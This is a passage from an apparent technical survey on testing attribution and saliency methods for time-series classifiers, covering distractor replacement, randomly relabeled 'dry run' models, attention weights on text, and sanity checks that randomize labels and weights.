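| InceptionTime | 0.219 | 0.681 | 0.417 | 0.428 |

On ResNet, AUPRC and the degradation score rank the two classes' maps in opposite order. On InceptionTime, AUPRC is three times as high for class 1 as for the other class, but the degradation scores hardly differ. The paper's detailed results suggest that the reversal comes mostly from ResNet. InceptionTime's degradation score, averaged over methods and replacements, is higher for class 1 on five of the eight datasets.

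One possible reason is that a two-class network has to assign an overwritten series to one of its classes. If it assigns such series to class 1, overwriting can overturn a prediction of class 0 but only reinforce a prediction of class 1. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, an earlier study of four real datasets by the same group, proposed that classifiers learn to associate replacement values with classes, and introduced a penalty for uneven results. If two classes score 1 and 0, the average and the penalty are both 0.5, so the adjusted score is 0. The penalty shows that the results are uneven, but it can't show whether the maps or the replacement values caused this.

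With synthetic data, the designer can avoid this problem. Each series is a sum of noise, class feature and distractor, so the designer can subtract the old distractor and add a new one from the same generator. This leaves the noise unchanged, and if the distractor is independent of the noise and class feature, the new series could have occurred in training. Any standardization should come after the change. Removing the distractor without replacing it is equally safe if some training series had none, as in FreqSum. If every training series had one, a series without it would be unusual, so replacing it is better.

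If moving the distractor changes the output but changing its direction or height does not, the distractor's distance from the class feature may matter, perhaps because the network's filters cover both.

Realistic changes also matter because a classifier may behave differently on unrealistic inputs. Rawal and colleagues repeated an attack on LIME and SHAP in which a classifier uses a protected attribute, such as sex or race, on real inputs but behaves differently on artificial ones. The attack makes an irrelevant feature look important. They tested whether three measures could tell correct explanations from the false ones in ten settings. AXE, which uses only real inputs, succeeded in all ten. The other two measures alter the inputs, and one failed in three settings and the other in seven. Ordinary networks aren't designed to deceive, but they can also behave differently on unrealistic series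 than on real ones.

### Models with a known rule

If a method credits a distractor that the classifier ignores, it helps to know whether the method does so consistently. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" on models that are guaranteed to use certain features before explaining the model of interest. To guarantee this on real data, they reassign the labels of a two-class dataset, keeping each label with probability r and flipping it otherwise. They then insert a new feature that depends on the new label. Without that feature, no classifier can have an expected accuracy above the larger of r and 1 − r. At r = 0.5, the new label is random, so nothing in the original data helps predict it.

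They applied this to photographs of similar bird species, using five kinds of artifact, including watermarks and blurring. They trained 100 networks with r = 0.5, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. SHAP did best of the five methods on these networks. On average, it put 69% of its credit inside regions that covered 40% of the image, and the other 31% on parts that had nothing to do with the label. The methods often found the presence of a watermark more easily than its absence, so a map may mislead users about why a network made a negative prediction.

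The guarantee covers reliance on the artifact, but a network could still react a little to the bird. Placing the same artifact on different photographs and measuring the change in output would show how much. Without relabeling, a designer can be wrong even about which feature the network mainly uses. An earlier benchmark of dogs and birds gave each class its own type of background and treated the background as the only correct answer. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on these images could also reach high accuracy using only the animals.

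Their experiments with text include a true look-alike distractor. They gave beer reviews random labels and changed every article in one half of each review to "the" or "a" according to the label. In the other half, they changed all the articles to one of the two words at random. These articles use the same words but have no connection with the label. The networks exceeded 97% accuracy, so they must have used the informative articles.

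Zhou and colleagues then examined the networks' attention weights, which people sometimes use as an attribution map. When the random articles came first in the review, they received about 12.6% of the attention on average over 11 training runs and the informative ones received 12.0%, though the weights varied widely between runs. When the informative articles came first, they received 15.9% and the random ones 5.9%. Since the two kinds of article differ only in which half they occupy, the nearly equal attention in the first case suggests that the weights don't reliably show which half the network used. Zhou and colleagues didn't change the random articles to check whether the network ignored them.

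The same approach would work for time series. A designer could take real heartbeat recordings, assign labels by coin flip, insert a pulse that depends on the new label, and add a distractor that doesn't. The background would be realistic, and the designer would know the main evidence. The designer could train a second classifier on the same series, with labels that follow the distractor's direction, and check that the credit moves to the former distractor, as with the reversed rule in the two-bump test.

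Researchers can also set a network's weights by hand, so that its entire rule is known. *AttributionLab* (2023) argues for testing attribution methods in fully synthetic environments, but concedes that these may look primitive compared with real datasets and networks. If the rule is 3f and a method credits a distractor, the method is wrong, but a method that passes may still fail on a large trained network.

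### Random maps and random labels

Comparing a map with a random one shows whether it contains any information about the feature's location, but an older kind of test checks for information about the classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) trained one network on the correct labels and another on randomly permuted labels. The second network had to memorize its labels, and it reached over 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. They then compared the two networks' maps for the same test images. If the maps are alike, the method doesn't explain how the images relate to their labels.

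In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. The maps should change as the network loses what it has learned. Gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. For integrated gradients and input times gradient, the signs of the scores changed, but the maps still showed the outline of the object because both methods multiply by the input. The researchers warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

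Retraining the classifier on random labels can expose a method that passes a distractor test for the wrong reason. Suppose a method always highlights the tallest pattern, and the class feature is taller than the distractor. The method gives the distractor no credit and has a perfect AUPRC, but it never uses the classifier, so its maps would stay the same after retraining. Conversely, a map may change completely after retraining and still give a third of its credit to a distractor that the classifier does not use.

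An unchanged map is strong evidence against a method only if the two networks use different parts of the input. A network that memorizes random labels must tell the training series apart, and it can easily use the inserted patterns to do so. A correct map might therefore highlight the same pulse for both networks. Using a network with random weights avoids this problem because that network has not learned anything.

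For methods such as ShapeX, which learn patterns from the labels before they use the classifier, randomizing the classifier's weights is a better check than permuting the labels. Permuting the labels would change the learned patterns, so the maps would change even if the classifier had contributed almost nothing. Randomizing only the weights and keeping the learned patterns would show how much of the map depends on the classifier.
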